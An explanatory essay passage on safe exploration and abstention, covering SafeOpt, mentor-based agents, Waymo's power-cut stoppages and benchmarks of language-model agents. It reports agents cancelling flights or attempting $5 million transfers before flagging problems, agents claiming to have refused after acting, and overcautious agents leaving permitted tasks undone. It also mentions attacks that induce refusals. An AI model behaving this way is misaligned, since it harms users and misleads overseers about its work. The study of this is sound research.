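An agent can sometimes do without a mentor if it can measure how close it is to danger. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt for problems such as choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. Each setting the agent tries returns a noisy score, and the true score must never fall below a limit *h*.

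The agent starts from at least one setting that it knows is safe. It estimates the other scores with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over smooth curves, which also provides a confidence interval for each score. The scores may change by at most *L* per unit of distance. A new setting *x*′ joins the certain region if some setting *x* already in the region satisfies

*l*(*x*) − *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*

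where *l*(*x*) is the lower end of the confidence interval for *x*.

Suppose the settings are amounts of vinegar in a pickled filling, and a laboratory scores how well each filling keeps. A safe filling scores at least 50, and the score can change by at most 10 points per gram of vinegar. A filling with 10 g is known to be safe, and tests show it scores at least 78. The agent can then try anything within 2.8 g of that amount, from 7.2 g to 12.8 g. If tests at 12.8 g show a score of at least 70, the region extends up to 14.8 g. If tests at 7.2 g show only that the score is at least 51, the region extends down to 7.1 g.

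SafeOpt tries the most uncertain setting among those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the region. A simpler method that only searched for high scores within the region sometimes got stuck, because it skipped mediocre settings at the edge that would have led to better ones. Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on film ratings and on measurements from rats with spinal cord injuries. SafeOpt very rarely chose an unsafe option, while a standard method without a safety rule soon chose one.

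SafeOpt cannot cross an unsafe gap. Suppose the score is below 50 between 16 g and 20 g of vinegar, but rises to 85 at 24 g. As the agent approaches 16 g, the scores fall towards 50 and the formula permits smaller and smaller steps. Measurements below 16 g cannot rule out that everything above it is unsafe, so Sui and colleagues compare SafeOpt only with the best setting safely reachable from the start. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) avoids the problem by assuming more about the starting set. A mentor could also give the agent a second starting point by demonstrating a safe recipe with 24 g.

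*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) uses the upper end of the interval instead, which lets the search jump between separate safe regions. This weakens the guarantee. If the upper end is one standard deviation above the estimate, the formula guarantees only a 16% chance that a chosen setting is safe.

Even the original guarantee is hard to obtain in practice. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that the confidence intervals require a known limit on the unknown curve's complexity, and designers can rarely derive this limit from what they know. Every implementation they were aware of used a rule of thumb instead and so lost the guarantee. Their alternative needs only limits on how fast the score changes and on the measurement error. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications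 for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of methods that rely on the complexity limit.

### What each method assumes

| | Similarity | Hypotheses | Source of new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | copying the mentor in a similar case is nearly as safe | the mentor's rule is in a known, limited set | a mentor |
| Cohen and Hutter | none | the true world and the mentor's policy are among the models | a mentor, and the agent's observations |
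| Ebtekar and Cohen | none | the true world is among the models | one or more mentors, and the agent's observations |
| SafeOpt | similar settings have similar scores | the curve's complexity has a known limit | measured scores and a safe starting set |

The three methods with a mentor need someone whose own actions are safe. She doesn't have to recognise every dangerous plan the agent might propose, which can be much harder. SafeOpt instead needs detectable signs that a danger is near. The agent can infer from a score of 52 that it is close to the limit, but a jar with botulism toxin doesn't look any worse than a good one.

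All three methods with a mentor also assume realizability, but of different things. Plaut and colleagues' method requires knowing only the kind of rule the mentor follows, which may be much simpler than the world. The Bayesian agents' set of models must include a true model of the world. An enormous set makes this more plausible, but also makes the agents impossible to run.

### A poison that the features barely show

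Whether local generalization holds depends on how the designer describes the cases. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, local generalization could fail for spots described only by size, although a better description would place the two far apart.

A poison can cause a much larger jump. Suppose the agent records the age of each filling in hours and its toxin content in grams, and a millionth of a gram is deadly. Two tubs are 2 hours old, but one is clean and the other contains a millionth of a gram of toxin. A cook who sees both readings serves the first and throws away the second. Copying her first answer for the second tub would make a death nearly certain, so local generalization holds only if *L* is about a million. The bounds on regret are proportional to *L*, so a bound of 0.004 would become 4,000,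 which doesn't limit a probability because probabilities never exceed 1.

The agent doesn't need to know *L*, so it gets no warning that the bound has become useless. It may serve the second tub after finding it very close to the first. To fix this, the designer would have to know that the toxin matters. She could then record whether a filling contains any, as 0 or 1. The tubs would be a full unit apart, and an *L* of 1 would be enough.

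If the agent doesn't record toxin, the two tubs have the same description. The mentor in the model acts on that description, so she has to treat them alike. If she serves both, local generalization holds perfectly, and the agent has zero regret even when it poisons a customer, because she would have poisoned the same customer. The model doesn't cover a mentor who runs her own toxin test and treats the tubs differently.

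Plaut and colleagues also prove that simple rules and evenly spread cases do not make up for a lack of local generalization. Suppose a scale has 10,000 equal bands, and the mentor acts differently in only one of them. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps has at least a 90% chance of never asking about that band, although about 100 cases will fall in it. In the theorem, a wrong refusal is also catastrophic. If refusing were safe, the agent could avoid the poison by serving only from bands it had asked about, but those would be at most a tenth of the total.

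SafeOpt has the same weakness as local generalization because it also assumes that nearby settings are similarly safe. The Bayesian agents do better if the toxin reading is in the record. "Someone serves a filling with a toxin reading above zero" is a simple event. If it has never happened, a sufficiently cautious agent leaves it to the mentor, however small the reading. Without a reading, no program can recognise the event from the record when the agent serves the tub, so the guarantee does not cover it.

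## When holding back is costly or unsafe

An agent that leaves a doubtful tub to its mentor has to do something until she answers. Suppose the burrito agent waits three hours with all its tubs on the counter. A tub that had been out for 2 hours, inside the certain region, has now been out for 5, past the true limit of 4. The agent has served nothing unsafe, but its waiting has spoiled good food. So whether abstaining is safe (premise 4) depends on what the agent does instead of acting, and whether the region is large enough for the task (premise 2) depends on how often the agent has to abstain.

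### Refusing, stopping, deferring and asking

A driver who doubts she can handle an icy mountain road can *refuse* the trip before she leaves. Halfway up, she can *stop* the car, *defer* by giving the wheel to a more experienced passenger, or *ask* that passenger for advice while she keeps driving. All four count as abstention, but their consequences differ. If she refuses, everyone stays at home. If she stops on a blind bend, she may cause the crash she was trying to avoid. Deferring works only if there is a better driver in the car, and asking works only if the answer comes before the next bend.

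A surgeon who has doubts before the first incision can often postpone the operation, although the patient stays ill for longer. Once she has clamped an artery, the tissue beyond the clamp has no blood supply, so every minute of inaction does harm. She may then have to take a step she is unsure of because the alternatives are worse.

Chow's rule accounts for this, because its threshold for acting falls as abstaining becomes more harmful. If a wrong step has a loss of 100 and stopping midway has a loss of 60, the surgeon should go ahead if she is more than 40% sure. An agent that may act only on sure cases can't lower its threshold. Midway through a task it may be unsure about every option, including stopping, and then the restriction doesn't determine what it should do.

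An agent is more likely to become unsure partway through a long task. Suppose it has a 95% chance of being sure about each step, independently of the others, and stops when it is unsure. In a 20-step task, it refuses at the first step 5% of the time, gets stuck at a later step 59% of the time, and finishes 36% of the time.

### What a safe default requires

A *safe default* is something an agent can do without further help whenever it is unsure about all its other options. The burrito agent's safe default might be to turn off the gas and put all the food in the fridge. Premise 4 requires a default that meets three conditions.

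Holding back when unsure works only if there is a harmless option to fall back on. An agent whose fridge has broken down has no such option, and a surgeon who has clamped an artery may not have one either.

The default also has to stay reachable at every step. A plane can't stop in mid-air, so a pilot's default is to land, and she needs enough fuel to reach a runway throughout the flight. Similarly, an agent has to check before each action that it could still reach its default afterwards. This check makes the certain region smaller because it can rule out actions that are harmless in themselves, just as a plane may have to take a longer route across an ocean to stay near runways.

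Finally, the default has to work when many agents use it at once. One car can wait at the roadside, but hundreds can't wait on the same stretch of road. Asking for help has the same limit. Suppose 800 cars normally send 200 questions an hour to a staff that can answer 300. If one event makes every car ask at once, the last one waits 2 hours and 40 minutes. The theorems about agents with mentors limit how often a single agent asks in the long run, not how many agents ask at once, and cars that run the same software tend to become unsure at the same time and for the same reason.

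### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco's electricity customers, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo driverless taxis stopped around the city. Some stopped in the middle of intersections, according to Fortune (2025), and other drivers had to swerve around them.

*Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but they sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and some of them held up traffic while they waited. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

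*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city, repeats figures that Waymo disclosed. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars operating in the affected area had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes, or about two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but that figure seems to be the number of stoppages, not cars.

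In 96% of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two. City records show that first responders moved cars in at least four incidents.

A few long stoppages caused most of the documented harm. One disabled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Stalled cars also blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. A 911 dispatcher who called Waymo's hotline for first responders spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, so the city couldn't quickly get help with the cars that were waiting for assistance. SFMTA cautions that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

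Stopping and asking both failed as safe defaults that day. A car that waits in a traffic lane may keep its passengers safe but endanger a patient who needs an ambulance. Asking requires a working connection, and the power cut had disrupted mobile phone networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, some robotaxis were blocking others. Somebody might have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

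At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide and had improved its staffing for major incidents. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary, Waymo and city officials agreed that first responders had to move disabled cars too often.

Waymo also reduced how often its cars need to ask for help. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), the company can now tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut, so the cars can cross dark intersections without contacting anyone. In effect, this information moves dark signals from the boundary region into the certain region. It does not give the cars a better default for the next event that confuses all of them, which Axios suggests could be an earthquake, a flood or a fire.

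### Agents that act first and notice later

Waymo's cars held back more often than their support staff could handle. Agents built on language models, by contrast, often hold back too rarely. *AgentAbstain*, published in July 2026, tests them on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, with tools for jobs such as booking travel and managing files.

The two tasks in a pair differ by one change to the instruction, the tools or the environment that gives the agent a reason not to act in one of them. In one pair, the agent has to confirm that a policy draft is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing on it. In the version where it should abstain, the file's label gives 2024 but the official registry gives 2025. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts in the version where it should and abstains in the other, by refusing or asking for clarification. Always acting or always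 refusing therefore scores zero, and choosing at random scores at most 25%.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and 13 models scored below 50%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should act, but only 59.1% of those where they should abstain. A model that completed the version of a task where it should act was, if anything, slightly less likely to abstain correctly on the other version. The models were also no more careful when an action, such as sending an email, would change something than when they only had to write a report.

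When agents should have abstained, they did so properly in 59.9% of runs. In another 17.8%, they took no harmful action but did not say they were holding back, so a user might have thought the job was done. In 19.7%, they went ahead. In the remaining 2.6%, they acted and then claimed to have refused.

Some of these agents acted irreversibly before they flagged the problem. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. An agent that checked whether it could rebook before cancelling could still fall back on the safe default of leaving the original booking alone. But checking is not always enough, because in 74% of the failures where the reason to abstain came up during the work, the agent encountered that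 reason and carried on.

The newest models in that test include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on a different set of 60 pairs, so its scores are not directly comparable. GPT-6 Astra got 70.0% of pairs right and Claude Opus 5 got 38.3%.

They also compared ways of improving a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Adding an instruction about abstaining raised its correct abstentions from 37 to 41 out of 60, but lowered the number of feasible tasks it completed from 41 to 38 out of 60. The researchers then repeatedly revised the *harness*, the software that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools, in response to failures on other tasks. For example, they added a check on whether missing information could still be found. With the revised harness, Luna abstained correctly 50 times and completed 46 feasible tasks, and GPT-6 Astra got 80.0%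 of pairs right. An agent can therefore become both more careful and more useful if it gets better at distinguishing tasks it can complete from those it should abstain from.

### Giving agents a way to quit

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave agents an explicit option to quit. They used ToolEmu, in which a language model simulates the results of an agent's actions, so a mistake with a bank account or a door lock harms nobody. The 144 scenarios contain well-meant instructions that leave out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, and the agent might let in the wrong person.

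The researchers tested 12 models with three sets of instructions. The first did not mention quitting, and the second allowed the agent to quit. The third required the agent to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely, which is close to telling it to act only on sure cases. Another language model then rated each run for safety and helpfulness on scales from 0 to 3.

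Just allowing agents to quit raised safety by 0.17 points on average. Telling them when they must quit raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. But these averages include several models that rarely quit, and Llama 3.1 8B never did. Among the five models that quit more than a quarter of the tasks, safety rose by about 0.73 and helpfulness fell by about 0.15. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and lost almost no helpfulness, while GPT-4o quit 58% and lost 0.31.

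Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. The scores support this, since those five models averaged about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness when they could not quit. For the same reason, we can learn little from the experiment about ordinary work, where quitting would give up more useful help. Quitting also ended the task immediately, whatever the agent had already done, so it did not guarantee a safe stopping point.

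### Permitted tasks left undone

An agent may also refuse work that it could do safely. In *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each of 300 pairs contains the same request in two situations, and a rule permits the action in only one of them. For example, a user asks an agent to pay a supplier $42,800, and the person who approved the payment has a limit of $50,000 in one situation and $30,000 in the other. The table shows what four of the ten models did when they could look up all the relevant facts. The last column is the selective risk, calculated from only completed permitted tasks and prohibited actions.

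| Model | Permitted tasks completed | Prohibited actions taken | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 51.0% | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 5.3% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 66.3% | 4.0% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 92.0% | 77.3% | 45.7% |

GPT-6 Luna broke the rules least often but left nearly half of the permitted tasks undone. Excessive caution explains only part of this, since agents also made invalid moves or failed to finish. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed many more permitted tasks at almost the same selective risk, so a model can do more without becoming much less reliable. The GPT and Claude models in this test were small, fast versions, and larger ones may behave differently.

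The researchers then hid a fact that the agent needed and offered a tool that would reveal it. When the action was prohibited, GPT-6 Luna used the tool in most cases and then usually held back. When the action was permitted, it completed only 38.7% of the tasks, compared with 68.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In one case, it learned that an invoice was unpaid and that an earlier payment had been reversed, so it was allowed to pay. But it stopped to ask whether the invoice belonged to the supplier, because the invoice record did not name the supplier. A careful accountant might have asked the same question, but Zhang and colleagues count this as a needless abstention.

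Other agents almost never refuse needlessly. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), which used older models, found that agents wrongly declared a solvable planning problem unsolvable in only 1 of 1,440 attempts. But when the problem was unsolvable, they recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), agents analysing scientific data could answer that the data were insufficient. They never gave this answer when the data were intact, and gave it in 57% of runs when the researchers had withdrawn the data.

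Outsiders can also induce an agent to hold back from legitimate work, as Xiao (2026) found in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*.

### Who gets turned away

An average action rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 90% of a canteen's customers order chicken and 10% order beans, and the agent has seen far fewer examples of beans. If it is sure about 80% of the chicken fillings but only 20% of the bean fillings, its overall action rate is 74%, yet it turns away four out of five people who order beans. Lowering its threshold for beans would let it serve more of these customers but would give them riskier food, so collecting more examples of beans would be fairer.

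Such differences can arise even if nobody records which group a person belongs to. An agent that abstains whenever two documents disagree will more often delay people who have recently changed their names. *AgentAbstain* and *EpiSEM-Bench* compare kinds of task, not groups of people, so they don't measure how large these differences are in practice. Abstention can also burden someone who never dealt with the agent, such as the patient waiting for the delayed ambulance.

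### How much work is left

The paired tests provide the most direct evidence about premise 2. In *EpiSEM-Bench*, the three models that rarely broke the rules still completed between half and two thirds of the permitted tasks. Some of the remaining tasks were beyond their skill, so the shortfall probably overstates how much work their caution ruled out. But these models relied on their own judgment about when to act, with no guarantee of how rarely they would break the rules. Methods that offer a guarantee have often let systems do less on their own. For example, the two robots that used conformal prediction asked for help in most trials.

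In the quitting experiment, where almost every task was risky, Claude 4 Sonnet went ahead with only 28% of its tasks. If such tasks made up 5% of a job and the agent did all the others as usual, it would still do about 96% of the work. The effect of caution on a real job therefore depends heavily on how often doubtful cases come up, which a test made up of doubtful cases can't measure.

During the power cut, Waymo's cars had about 23 long stoppages for every 100 dark signals they crossed, and some of those stoppages may have had other causes. The cars could therefore handle most of the dark signals. The remaining cases caused trouble because the cars had no safe way to wait. Enlarging the set of cases the cars are sure about makes such cases rarer, but it doesn't make waiting safer.
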